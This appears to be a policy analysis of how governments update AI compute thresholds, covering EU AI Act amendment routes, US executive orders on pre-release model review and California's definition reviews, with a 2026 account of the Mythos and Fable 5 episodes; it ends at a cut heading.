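The Commission can change how it interprets the Act by issuing new guidelines, without a vote in the European Parliament or the Council, which represents national governments. In 2025 this took about three months, from a consultation in April to publication in July. The Commission could use guidelines to set 10^23 FLOP as the threshold for general-purpose models because the Act gives no number for that. It can't use them to change the 10^25 FLOP threshold, which is in the Act, but it could change which computation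 developers have to count. A company that disagrees can go to court, since only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation.

The Commission can also designate a single model, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. The European Commission's published text of *Article 52* sets no minimum period, so the timing depends on how quickly officials can gather evidence. The provider can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

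Designation can add models that the threshold misses but can't exempt harmless ones. Providers can contest a classification, but Article 52 allows this only "exceptionally", so it is poorly suited to exempting dozens of ordinary models. The Commission must publish and update a list of systemic-risk models, which should help outsiders judge whether the rule covers too many.

To change 10^25 itself, the Commission needs a delegated act. Article 51(3), in the version on the AI Act Service Desk, mentions better algorithms and more efficient hardware as possible reasons for one. The European Commission's *Article 97* gives the procedure:

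1. The Commission consults experts from each member state. It also normally publishes a draft for four weeks of public comment.
2. It adopts the act and notifies Parliament and the Council.
3. Each of them has three months to object, and either can extend this by another three. Either can block the act but not amend it.
4. If neither objects, the act enters into force. This can happen sooner if both say in advance that they won't object.

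The process therefore takes about four to seven months from the published draft to entry into force, plus the time to prepare the draft. If training compute grows 4.5-fold a year, it grows by a factor of 1.7 to 2.4 in those four to seven months. The Commission should choose a number that suits the date the act takes effect, not the date officials begin work.

A delegated act can change the compute threshold and, according to a European Commission explanation, could also introduce additional thresholds. But the EU treaties allow delegated acts to change only the non-essential parts of a law, and Article 51(3) mentions amending thresholds and supplementing benchmarks. Removing compute from the Act altogether, or starting the duties at training instead of release, would probably require a full amendment.

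Article 51(3) requires a change only "when necessary", which leaves the timing largely to the Commission. By contrast, an EU law on pesticides and disinfectants for non-farm use required the Commission to adopt delegated acts on hormone-disrupting chemicals by December 2013. The Commission missed the deadline, Sweden sued, and the EU's General Court ruled against the Commission two years after the deadline. Article 51(3) sets no deadline for changing the 10^25 threshold, so a similar case would be much harder to win.

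### Full amendment and scheduled reviews

A full amendment can change anything in the Act, but only the Commission can propose one, and Parliament and the Council must both agree. The original Act took about three years, from the proposal in 2021 to publication in July 2024, according to the European Parliament. The 2026 amendment, called the Digital Omnibus on AI, took about eight months from draft to taking effect. The Commission published the draft on 19 November 2025, according to *AI Act EN Omnibus Redline* (2026), a marked-up copy by the law firm Osborne Clarke. Parliament approved the amended text on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The Council agreed on 29 June, and the law took effect on 27 July.

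The amendment responded to legislators' failed assumption that technical standards and national authorities would be ready before the duties for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring, began to apply. The preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) acknowledges that both were late and that compliance had become more burdensome than expected. The amendment postpones the duties to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. Most of the duties would otherwise have applied from 2 August 2026, six days after the amendment took effect. That deadline probably explains much of the amendment's speed, and an outdated compute threshold creates no comparable deadline.

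In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) criticises the amendment for mostly buying time and making changes that were "more cosmetic than real". European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of civil liberties groups, argues in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that reopening the law weakened safeguards and encouraged industry to lobby for further changes. EDRi also objects that legislators rushed in new bans on AI-generated sexual images although the Act already had a review process for prohibited practices.

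Article 112 of the EU AI Act requires the European Commission to check every year whether to amend the lists of prohibited practices and high-risk uses, but not the compute threshold. The Commission must also report on the whole Act by 2 August 2029 and every four years after that. The report does not itself change the Act, although the Commission must propose amendments where appropriate. Waiting for the report before starting an amendment would therefore delay the change.

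The Commission must evaluate the AI Office's powers and resources by August 2028. That evaluation may matter more for the threshold than the full report, because officials can't use the faster routes without enough staff to produce the evidence.

### Executive orders and agency rules in the United States

A US president can revoke an executive order with a signature, without presenting any evidence, and the revocation can take effect the same day. But an order can't repeal a statute. If an agency has turned the order into a regulation, that regulation stays in force until the agency repeals it. Congress can override an order by statute, the next president can reverse it, and courts can block it if it exceeds the president's authority.

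The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 usually requires a federal agency to follow the same steps whether it is making, changing or repealing a rule. The agency must publish a proposal, invite comments, answer the important ones and explain its decision. The 16 rules that GAO examined in 2009 took about four years on average, ranging from one year to nearly 14. An agency can skip the comment period if it has good cause. Export controls are largely exempt from the procedure, which helps explain how the Commerce Department replaced its interconnect limit for AI chips in about a year.

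Courts can overturn a repeal if the agency has not justified it properly. The leading case, *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), involved a rule based on an assumption that turned out to be wrong. In 1977 the Transportation Department required new cars to protect people who did not fasten a seat belt, either with airbags or with belts that closed automatically. It expected manufacturers to put airbags in about 60% of cars. By 1981 manufacturers planned to use automatic belts in about 99%, and owners could easily detach most of these. The agency concluded that the rule might save few lives and rescinded it.

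The Supreme Court ruled that the agency had acted arbitrarily because it had not considered simply requiring airbags. Even if the agency was right that its old assumption had failed, that did not justify repeal when an obvious fix was available. A federal agency that wanted to repeal a compute threshold because small models had become dangerous would likewise have to explain why it had not added a capability test.

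In *FCC v. Fox* (2009), the Court considered a change of policy on swearing in broadcasts. It held that an agency changing course must acknowledge the change and give good reasons, but doesn't have to prove the new policy is better than the old one. The agency must explain itself in more detail if the new policy relies on facts that contradict its earlier findings, or if people have made serious plans based on the old policy. The first condition will often apply when an agency abandons a failed assumption. An agency that has recorded its assumptions and signposts in advance will find the explanation easier to write.

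Agencies also now have less freedom to reinterpret a statute. Under the *Chevron* doctrine of 1984, courts accepted any reasonable agency reading of an ambiguous law, so an agency could switch from one reasonable reading to another. *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) ended this deference, and judges now decide for themselves which reading is best. If Congress regulated "frontier models" without defining them, an agency that first defined them by compute and later by capability could lose in court even if both definitions were reasonable.

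Congress can avoid much of this problem by expressly authorising an agency to set and update the definition, as the FRONTIER Act would for its thresholds. Courts would still check that the agency had stayed within its authority and given adequate reasons. Congress can also overturn a new regulation by a simple majority in each chamber if the president agrees. The agency then can't issue a substantially similar rule without new legislation.

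Congress can replace any of these rules by statute without proving that the facts have changed. But a bill must pass both chambers and usually needs 60 of the 100 senators to end debate. The House passed the email privacy bill unanimously, but it failed in the Senate. State legislatures can be faster. New York amended the RAISE Act within about three months.

### California's yearly review of its definitions

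California's SB 53 requires a yearly review of its definitions. The first report is due by 1 January 2027, and the state's official listing of these reports, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, gives no end date.

According to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page, the law's definitions should keep applying to models at the frontier and to well-resourced developers. The department must consult companies, academics and others, and follow any federal definition that fits the law's purposes. It must also favour definitions that are simple, that outsiders can verify and that developers can apply before training. Compute meets these three conditions much better than capability tests do, so the department could have good legal grounds for keeping a compute-based definition even if the tests were better at finding dangerous models.

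The department said it would review only public input received before 1 June 2026 for the first report. The Hugging Face incident happened after that date, and so did OpenAI's release of its pretraining losses. But the department must assess recent developments itself, so it can still take both into account.

California's legislators have repeatedly reduced the power behind this review. SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed, would have required a state agency to update the definition of a covered model every year by regulation, according to the California Legislature's summary. An early version of SB 53 would have let the attorney general update the definition of a large developer by rulemaking, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. By September 2025, legislators had replaced this power with recommendations. The committee's analysis from that month, *SB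 53 (Wiener)* (2025), lists the change among several that addressed opponents' concerns.

The department can identify a failed definition but can't fix it. If its first report recommends a change and legislators pass an ordinary bill in 2027, the change would take effect on 1 January 2028. An urgency bill could take effect sooner, but it needs a two-thirds vote in each house.

### Three ways to keep a threshold current

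In a study for the Joint Research Centre, Erben and colleagues compare three ways to update a compute threshold before it causes problems.

Automatic indexing ties the threshold to the largest models, for example by setting it at one tenth of the largest known training run. If that run used 6 × 10^26 FLOP, the threshold would be 6 × 10^25. Nobody has to decide when to raise it, but developers can't easily predict it, and a leading company could influence it by choosing what to disclose. If one company announced a run of 6 × 10^27 FLOP, the threshold would rise tenfold and the rule would stop covering some rivals' models, even though those models hadn't changed. Indexing to the trend across several large models would reduce this problem. Indexing also doesn't account for better training methods, so it could raise the threshold while small models were becoming more dangerous.

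Under periodic review, officials reconsider the compute threshold on fixed dates, after consulting companies and experts. They have time to weigh the evidence, but developers can schedule training or disclosures around the dates, and a breakthrough may come just after a review. The threshold also has to last until the next review. At recent growth rates, a threshold reviewed every six months must allow for compute to double. Since large training runs take two to six months, Erben and colleagues suggest publishing a likely range for future thresholds so that developers can plan.

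Under continuous assessment, an expert body monitors the evidence constantly and can call for a change whenever one is needed. It can respond quickly and build expertise, but it needs many skilled staff and rules that keep its decisions transparent. Companies face more uncertainty because a change could come at any time, and they could try to influence the body's decisions by timing their disclosures.

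Erben and colleagues tentatively prefer continuous assessment. In their executive summary, they recommend reviews twice a year, with an expert body able to call an extra one. That combination seems sensible because fixed dates would prevent officials from postponing reviews indefinitely. The Commission would still need to fit the reviews into the work of the 36-person unit that Stan described.

All of these methods still require legal authority. In the EU, continuous assessment could produce a recommendation overnight, but changing the threshold would still require a delegated act. The Commission might try to put an indexing formula into a single delegated act so that later changes would be automatic. It is unclear whether Article 51(3) permits this, because Parliament and the Council would lose the chance to object to each new threshold.

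### How often governments revise rules as planned

McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010), in *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, looked for American programmes that routinely update their rules as knowledge improves. To count as planned adaptation, a programme had to commit in advance to reviewing a policy and make a systematic effort to gather new evidence for the review. Five of the 32 initiatives they examined qualified, covering air pollution, aircraft safety, medicines, human nutrition and animal nutrition.

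More than half of the 32 programmes failed because the researchers could not confirm that anyone had carried them out or that they had changed rules in substance. Six were promises to review rules every two, three or five years. Other programmes changed rules without gathering new evidence, or gathered evidence without changing the rules. The highway safety agency, for example, published studies of how well its past rules had worked, but its staff knew of no case in which it had used them to adjust a rule. McCray and colleagues found their cases through informal enquiries, so five in 32 is not a reliable estimate for all regulation. The cases do show that an official promise of review is weak evidence that a review will happen.

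The air pollution programme comes closest to what a compute threshold needs. Congress required the Environmental Protection Agency to review its standards every five years. The agency often finished late and began several reviews only after lawsuits. But Congress also paid for a ten-year research programme on airborne particles, timed to inform the reviews. The agency first regulated the total amount of particles, then only those smaller than 10 micrometres, and later those smaller than 2.5, because studies linked smaller particles more strongly to illness. It changed what it measured as well as the limits. The Commerce Department took more than a decade to replace its own measure, MTOPS.

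In all five programmes, one group assessed the evidence and another decided on the rule. After aircraft cargo doors failed in flight in 1974, Congress made the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes, fully independent of the Transportation Department. By one count, authorities have adopted over 80% of its recommendations. Under SB 53, one body also recommends and another decides, but the law sets up no research programme like the one on particles. McCray and colleagues also found that the push for planned adaptation came from outside the agencies. Officials worried about their budgets, about looking indecisive and about enforcing a rule that might soon change.

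Studies of retrospective review, in which agencies re-examine existing rules, give mixed results. The White House budget office asked the public which rules needed changing and reported in 2002 that people had named 71. Agencies had to defend 23 of them in writing. McCray and colleagues report that the office seems to have abandoned the exercise by 2004. GAO found in 2007 that nine agencies had completed more than 1,300 reviews in about six years, and that reviews they chose to do led to changes more often than reviews the law required. In 2014, GAO examined 246 reviews done under an order from President Obama and found that more than 90% had led agencies to revise, clarify or remove a rule.

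Agencies largely chose which old rules to review and had reason to choose those they already wanted to change, so the high rate in 2014 doesn't mean that most old rules are faulty. A compulsory review may lead to fewer changes but still be worthwhile if it covers rules that an agency would prefer not to examine.

### Automatic expiry

A sunset clause ends a rule on a set date unless somebody renews it. The rule's supporters must therefore show that it still works, and politicians cannot keep an outdated rule by doing nothing. This is useful for AI rules, whose assumptions may last only a few years.

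Between 1976 and 1981, 36 American states passed sunset laws, mostly to make legislators review state agencies. The political scientist Richard Kearney reported in 1990 that about a dozen had repealed or suspended theirs. Reviews took a lot of legislators' time, and many agencies under review were small licensing boards whose abolition would save little money.

A useful rule can also expire by neglect or because a few people block its renewal. The US programme for protecting chemical plants from terrorists lapsed in July 2023. The House had voted 409 to 1 to extend it, but one senator prevented a quick vote. Federal inspectors lost their authority over about 3,200 high-risk sites.

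Legislators may also renew a law without much scrutiny. The USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 gave investigators new powers, and 16 of its provisions were due to expire at the end of 2005. In 2006 Congress made 14 of them permanent and added some safeguards, so the deadline prompted real debate. But in 2010 it extended the other two for a year without changing them, and it kept extending them until both lapsed in 2020.

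Each renewal gives lobbyists another chance to weaken a rule. Large companies can afford to lobby every few years, but public-interest groups may not be able to. EDRi's complaint about the 2026 amendment shows that the same risk exists whenever legislators reopen a law, but a sunset clause guarantees that they will reopen it.

A large number of expiry dates can also overwhelm an agency. In January 2021 the US health department adopted a rule under which most of its regulations would expire unless it reviewed them on schedule. The department had found that 85% of its regulations from before 1990 had never been edited. The next administration withdrew the rule before it took effect, partly because the reviews would have taken staff away from other work.

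Legislators can reduce these risks by choosing what happens if nobody acts. The Commission's power to change the 10^25 threshold runs for five years from August 2024, but it renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects. The Commission must report on the power at least nine months before the period ends. Similarly, if officials did not confirm or replace a threshold by a set date, a temporary number based on an index could apply while the safety duties continued. For AI safety rules, this seems better than letting the whole rule expire.

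### The routes compared

The times below are rough, and most exclude the work of gathering evidence.

| Route | Who acts | What they must show | Time | How others can block it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order | President | Legal authority, but no evidence | Same day | Courts, Congress or the next president |
| EU designation of one model | Commission | That the model meets the Act's criteria | No fixed period | Provider can seek reassessment or go to court |
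| EU guidelines | Commission | A reading consistent with the Act | About three months in 2025 | Court of Justice can reject the reading |
| EU delegated act | Commission | That the threshold no longer reflects the state of the art | Four to seven months from the published draft | Parliament or the Council can object |
| EU full amendment | Commission proposes, Parliament and the Council decide | Enough political support | Eight months for the 2026 amendment, three years for the original Act | Either legislative body can refuse |
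| California definition review | Department of Technology recommends, legislators decide | Evidence on whether the definitions still fit | Yearly report, then usually up to a year for a bill | Legislators can ignore the report, or the governor can veto the bill |
| US federal regulation | Agency | Good reasons, with more detail if the facts have changed | One to 14 years in GAO's sample | Courts or Congress |
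| EU scheduled review | Commission | Findings on how the whole Act is working | First report by August 2029, then a full amendment | Commission can decide not to propose a change |
| US federal statute | Congress and the president | Enough political support | No limit, and 38 years for the Delaney Clause | Either chamber, 41 senators or a presidential veto |

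## The EU compute threshold from 2023 to 2026

The European Commission has had the power to change the 10^25 FLOP threshold since August 2024. By mid-2025, experts had advised it to raise the threshold, and France and Germany wanted it to do so. Yet there is no public sign that it had proposed or adopted a delegated act on the threshold by early December 2026. The Commission had both the evidence and the legal power to act, so the delay must have another cause.

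### How legislators chose 10^25

EU legislators settled on the 10^25 threshold in the negotiations that ended in December 2023. Algolia's *Article 52a* reproduces a text from the provisional agreement that already included both the threshold and the Commission's duty to amend it. The Act and its preamble don't explain why legislators chose 10^25 instead of, say, 3 × 10^25. They probably wanted a round number just below the training compute of the best models of the day. GPT-4 was above the threshold, but few other models were.

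The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of questions and answers, described 10^25 as an initial threshold. It cited an estimate that training a model with that much compute cost tens of millions of euros, and said that only a handful of companies made systemic-risk models.

Legislators expected the compute threshold to change, and they wrote in the preamble that benchmarks should supplement it. They also wanted any threshold to be a strong predictor of a model's capabilities and risks, according to *CHAPTER V*, the law firm Hannes Snellman's copy of these provisions.

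The European Commission explains that the category is mainly for the most advanced models at any given time. Unless the threshold rises, the category will include more and more models that are no longer among the most advanced.

### Advice from experts and industry

Between September 2024 and June 2025, the Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC 2025) coordinated outside experts who wrote six reports on how to classify models. One was the study in which Erben, Negele and colleagues suggested 10^26. The experts worked closely with the AI Office, so its staff probably knew the main findings well before the reports came out in October 2025.

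A second group of experts spent nine months drafting the EU's code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. The chairs responsible for its safety chapter issued a statement the same day, which appears in *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online copy kept by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. The chairs wrote that they had assumed only about 5 to 15 providers would have to follow the chapter, and had repeatedly told the AI Office so. They said the threshold may have been appropriate when it applied to a handful of models, but estimates suggested it would cover hundreds within a few years.

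The chairs listed four things the Commission could do:

- Update the threshold.
- Give providers a fast and reliable way to contest their classification.
- Explore thresholds based on capabilities or other factors.
- Announce that it would enforce the duties only for risks specific to the most advanced models.

The Commission partly did the second with the procedure for contesting a classification in its guidelines, published later that month.

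On 30 July Bertuzzi reported that experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported a new threshold and a way to rebut the presumption. Bengio was one of the chairs, so his support was not independent of their statement.

*Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, an industry submission in the German parliament's lobbying register, asked for a delegated act raising the threshold to 10^26, ideally before the duties began on 2 August 2025. The Commission would have struggled to meet that date, because the submission responded to a consultation that opened in April and a delegated act normally takes at least four months.

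The submission described compute as an imperfect but practical measure for the time being. It proposed that the Commission let providers use capability tests instead if they preferred. A provider would then pick whichever test exempted its model, so the rule would miss more of the dangerous models than either test would alone. The submission also proposed that the Commission stop counting the compute used to make synthetic data, which would have lowered some models' official totals.

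### From the September briefing to the Digital Omnibus

The Commission planned to brief national governments about updating the threshold at the 18 September 2025 meeting of the European AI Board, where they coordinate on the Act. According to Bertuzzi, France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their companies. The Commission preferred to keep the change separate from its wider effort to simplify EU digital law.

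In October, Germany sent Brussels more than ten pages of requests for simplifying the EU's AI rules. They included classifying models by criteria beyond computing power, according to heise online's *Federal government wants to massively revise EU AI rules*. Germany was now asking for a different kind of measure, which is harder to develop than a higher compute threshold.

The Commission published its proposal, the Digital Omnibus on AI, in November. By February 2026, 21 governments had commented on a compromise text. The Council of the EU's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026) shows that France proposed writing a threshold of 10^26 into Article 51. France argued that the existing threshold no longer reflected the state of the art and imposed heavy duties on models with no proven systemic risk. In the same part of the document, Germany asked for clearer definitions,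 such as when a company that fine-tunes someone else's model becomes its provider. Germany also referred to its October paper, so it may not have dropped its earlier request.

Other governments wanted to keep the amendment narrow so that it would pass before August. Denmark said extending the deadlines should remain the main objective. Finland opposed adding anything that could complicate or delay the law, such as new prohibited practices. But legislators did add a ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent, so they could add a new subject when enough of them cared about it.

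In April 2026 the Commission still had not committed to updating the threshold. The final Omnibus, dated 8 July, did not change Article 51. The text from the European Parliament and Council mentions Article 51(3) only to restate the Commission's existing power to adopt delegated acts. The AI Act Service Desk marks amended passages in its consolidated version of the Act and has not marked Article 51.

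Most of the Omnibus concerns AI systems, not general-purpose models. As well as postponing the duties for high-risk systems, it does the following:

- It simplifies documentation for small and medium-sized companies and extends some of their privileges to slightly larger ones.
- It lets developers process sensitive personal data, under strict conditions, to detect and correct bias.
- It gives each country until August 2027 to open a "sandbox", a supervised environment for testing AI systems.
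- It makes the AI Office solely responsible for many systems whose developer also made the underlying model, and for AI built into very large online platforms and search engines.

That last change gives the AI Office more work. The Omnibus also entitles the office to "adequate resources" but leaves the amount to the normal budget process.

Legislators could have used the Omnibus to set a deadline for reviewing the threshold. They did set a deadline of 2 August 2027 for the Commission to adopt a different delegated act, on overlaps between the AI Act and product safety laws.

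### Whether the Commission has designated any models

Article 52 of the AI Act requires a public list of systemic-risk models, but none seems to have appeared by early December 2026. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* mentions a list of more than 180 organisations, but these had signed a code on labelling AI-generated content.

The drafting chairs named OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of the most advanced models on the EU market. Their statement has no legal force. It is not evidence that the Commission designated any of the three, and models above 10^25 FLOP don't need a designation.

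Without the list, outsiders have to use estimates such as Epoch AI's to judge how many models the rule covers. They also can't easily tell whether any provider has persuaded the Commission to exempt its model.

### Why the number stayed the same

The Commission does not appear to have given a public reason, so the evidence for each explanation is indirect.

Legal certainty may explain why the threshold was not raised, but it is a better reason for not switching to capability tests, because a company can't know the results before it trains a model. Bertuzzi described the threshold in April 2026 as an early test of how well adaptability and legal predictability fit together. Companies had been subject to the duties since August 2025, and a change shortly before fines became possible in August 2026 could have disrupted their plans. But a higher number would only have released companies from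 duties, and legislators had announced from the start that the number would change.

Officials may also have feared that raising the threshold would look like deregulation. In November, Euronews (2025) reported that progressive members of Parliament and civil society groups saw the simplification plan as dismantling protections. That fear could explain why the Commission wanted to deal with the threshold separately, but not why it then failed to do so. The Commission also proposed postponing the high-risk duties, which attracted the same criticism.

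There is more direct evidence of a staff shortage. The drafting chairs wrote that the AI Office's staff were exceptional but few, and that they constantly faced urgent deadlines. As a result, it was "nobody's job" to follow developments at the frontier and work out what they meant for the office. The chairs wanted a foresight unit to do this. They also supported expanding the AI safety unit to 100 people and the whole team implementing the Act to 200, with higher pay and faster hiring for technical experts. A year later, Stan reported that the unit responsible for the new enforcement powers had 36 people.

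However, outside experts had already done much of the technical work on the threshold. Raising it would have taken far less effort than designing a capability test, and would have left a small team with fewer models to supervise. The staff shortage is therefore a more convincing explanation for the lack of a better measure than for the lack of a higher threshold.

The people who wanted a change also disagreed about what it should be:

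| Who | When | Main request |
|---|---|---|
| Experts advising the Joint Research Centre | 2025 | 10^26, with regular reviews |
| Industry submission | 2025 | 10^26, with capability tests as an optional alternative |
| Chairs of the code's safety chapter | July 2025 | An updated threshold, easier rebuttal and work on other measures |
| Germany | October 2025 | Criteria beyond compute |
| France | February 2026 | 10^26, written into the Act itself |

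Despite this disagreement, the Commission could have raised the threshold to 10^26, which three of the five named, and added benchmarks later. But officials who expected to need a new measure soon might reasonably have thought it pointless to spend months changing the old one.

The Commission may have been cautious. A threshold of 10^26 would probably have excluded GPT-5, which came out a few weeks before the planned briefing. Officials had a good reason to reconsider if they noticed this, but there is no public evidence that they did.

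The record best supports a combination of disagreement over the measure, too few staff to resolve it, and no deadline like the one that sped up the Omnibus. Fear of appearing to deregulate has the weakest support. Caution remains a possible explanation, and it matters most for judging whether the Commission made a mistake.

### Whether leaving it alone was correct

The Commission may have been right to keep 10^25, even if it did so for poor reasons. Providers have to notify the Commission of models above the threshold, so raising it would have left staff to find and designate the best of the exempted models individually. If a missed model could do serious harm, a few dozen unnecessary classifications may be acceptable.

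The burden of an unnecessary classification was also fairly low at first. The duties applied from August 2025, so a provider still had paperwork to do, but the Commission could not fine providers of general-purpose models for falling short until August 2026.

The argument has been weaker since fines became possible, because developers of ordinary models now risk penalties. Experts wrote the details of the duties these developers face with 5 to 15 leading providers in mind. Each extra provider also takes up the AI Office's time. A unit of 36 has two or three people per provider when there are 15 providers, but less than one when there are 40.

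Keeping the 10^25 threshold would be easier to defend if the Commission had announced that it was doing so deliberately. It could have explained that too many capable models were below 10^26, promised to concentrate enforcement on the leading providers, and set a date for reconsidering. None of this required a delegated act. Companies would have known how long they could rely on the threshold, and outside experts could have checked the Commission's reasoning as new models appeared.

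## How the United States changed course on frontier models

President Trump reversed US policy on frontier models twice without Congress, while the European Commission left one number unchanged. He ended the federal reporting requirements on his first day in office, in January 2025. Sixteen months later, he signed an order inviting companies to show the government their most capable models before release.

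### What ended with Executive Order 14110

Biden's order required developers to tell the Commerce Department about planned or ongoing training runs above 10^26 operations, and to share their security measures and safety test results. That threshold was to apply until the department set its own technical conditions, which it was supposed to update regularly. In September 2024, after a pilot survey of developers, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports, but it had not adopted the rule when Trump took office.

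There is no public sign that anyone evaluated the reporting before Trump ended it. There was little to evaluate, since the only two models on Epoch AI's list with estimates above 10^26 came out after the revocation. Officials could have asked whether early notice of training runs was useful to them, but they could not have measured the precision of a threshold that hardly any model had crossed.

Trump revoked the order in a document that cancelled 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* quotes his campaign promise to repeal it as a "dangerous" obstacle to innovation. He was objecting to the regulation of AI development, which had nothing to do with whether compute tracks capability. Nobody had to address that question to revoke the order, although the Commerce Department would have had to justify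 repealing the bureau's regulation if it had been in force.

The new administration mostly replaced the order with policies to promote the industry. CSIS lists an AI Action Plan in July 2025, an order against state AI laws that December, and proposals for a light national law in March 2026. But voluntary testing continued at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's renamed AI Safety Institute. Since 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI had been offering models for testing before release, according to the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank. Officials had assumed that this informal early access to some models was enough, and that the government needed no process of its own for deciding which models to examine or who should get them first.

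### How Mythos weakened that assumption

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, it limited access to selected partners because the model was so good at hacking. It also committed $100 million to help those partners fix their systems. Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed*, an essay published later that month, points out that the company alone decided to limit access. No regulator could have demanded the limit, and no government could have stopped a wider release. Within weeks of the announcement, unauthorised users had reportedly gained access to the model.

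A software flaw stays dangerous until somebody patches it, and patching takes time. If a company puts a model like Mythos on general sale, attackers and defenders get it on the same day. The government has its own computers to protect, so it has a reason to see such a model early even if it trusts the developer completely.

Mythos is weaker evidence that companies can't be trusted to hold back a dangerous model, because Anthropic did hold it back. Just Security replies that the next company might not. Both points were plausible enough to change minds in the White House. Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, said officials were considering an order requiring models with major security implications to "go through a process" before release. Meanwhile, CAISI made testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

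### The events of June and July 2026

According to the lobbying firm BGR (2026), the draft order from May gave the government up to 90 days with a model, while some industry officials wanted 14. PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026) reports that Trump postponed a signing ceremony because he worried the policy would weaken America's technological edge. Less than two weeks later, on 2 June, he signed a version that set the limit at 30 days.

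The text, published as the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), is Executive Order 14409. It works in three steps:

1. Agencies develop a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses it to decide which are "covered frontier models".
2. A developer can ask whether a model it is still building is covered. If so, it can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners".
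3. The government and the developer choose those partners together, so that organisations such as operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defences.

Under the order, the 30 days run back from the release to trusted partners, not from the public release as many summaries have it, so the public might wait longer. The whole arrangement is voluntary, and one clause rules out reading the order as authority for mandatory licensing.

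Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 a week later, on 9 June. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to bar the company from giving any foreign national access to either model. Fortune (2026) reported that the ban applied inside the United States and to Anthropic's foreign staff. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig describes the directive as the first known use of export controls of this kind.

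According to Anthropic, the government was concerned about a way to bypass the safeguards that limited Fable 5's use for some cybersecurity tasks. Anthropic called the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written evidence. The government did not publish the directive, so outsiders must rely mainly on the company's account.

On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. The company said it did not think such a process "should become the long-term default", according to the risk-analysis firm RANE (2026). The Commerce Department lifted its controls on Anthropic's models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. GPT-5.6 became widely available on 9 July, after more testing. Most of these dates come from Hogue-Spears's *China’s “Mythos moment” is coming. Its release gate is already built*.

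### Whether this amounts to licensing

Conner (2026) calls the result a "de facto" licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*, an October article in Lawfare. He makes the case in detail in an article for the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank. He concedes that no single step created a licence, but argues that together the steps let the president decide what standards a model must meet, who sees it early and when the public gets it. After Anthropic lost access to its own market overnight, OpenAI had good reason to agree to a "voluntary" request. Axios then reported on 8 July that the administration had approved GPT-5.6.

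Some critics on the right agree. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued on 26 June that the order had been a preapproval system from the start.

The administration denies it. A White House official said of GPT-5.6 that "no such permission is required or granted". In a social media post quoted by the law firm King & Spalding, the White House said it was not overseeing AI models, because doing so would chill free speech and innovation.

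The denial is legally accurate. A licensing system makes it illegal to sell a product without permission, and no statute does that for AI models. Just Security adds that courts would quickly block a mandatory permit scheme that had no statute behind it. Conner's claim is about what companies expect to happen if they refuse, and the evidence for it is two cases. The Anthropic case does not show that the government punishes companies for skipping its review, because officials had not yet designed the review framework when the Commerce Department acted.

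Later releases would provide better evidence. Conner would be right if developers routinely waited for approval, or if officials retaliated against a developer that didn't wait. If some companies declined the review and released their models without trouble, the system would be voluntary in practice as well as on paper. The government has published no record that would show which of these has happened.

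A formal licence might suit developers better than the current arrangement, because an applicant usually gets published criteria, a deadline and a right of appeal. A company that agrees to an informal request has no decision to challenge in court. Anthropic responded to the June directive by saying that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process set out in statute, according to Defensemirror's *Anthropic Calls U.S. Order to Suspend Access to Fable 5* (2026). Conner also accepts that a president may need to restrict a model temporarily, but he wants Congress to attach conditions, including disclosure and judicial review.

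### A framework that outsiders cannot read

Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that officials had finished the framework by the 1 August deadline but would not disclose its contents, who had read it or when companies would start to use it. On 4 August, officials showed it to more than ten companies at a closed meeting. Five Democratic senators had just written to ask what criteria the government used. The White House had not put any one agency or official in charge, according to the Chinese news report *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026).

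People briefed on the meeting told reporters that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art".

The non-profit Protect Democracy requested the framework on 7 August and then sued for it (Allen, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, 2026). On 30 October the government withheld all 30 documents it had found, totalling 60 pages. The framework itself is seven pages long, according to an index of the documents described in Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). The government cited exemptions for classified information, material protected by other statutes and privileged internal documents.

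Officials have good reasons to keep the test questions secret, including the risk that the questions might reveal which weaknesses the NSA worries about. But those reasons don't apply to the whole framework. Officials could publish what kinds of ability they test, how they choose trusted partners and how many models they have reviewed without revealing any questions.

### Assumptions dropped, kept and added

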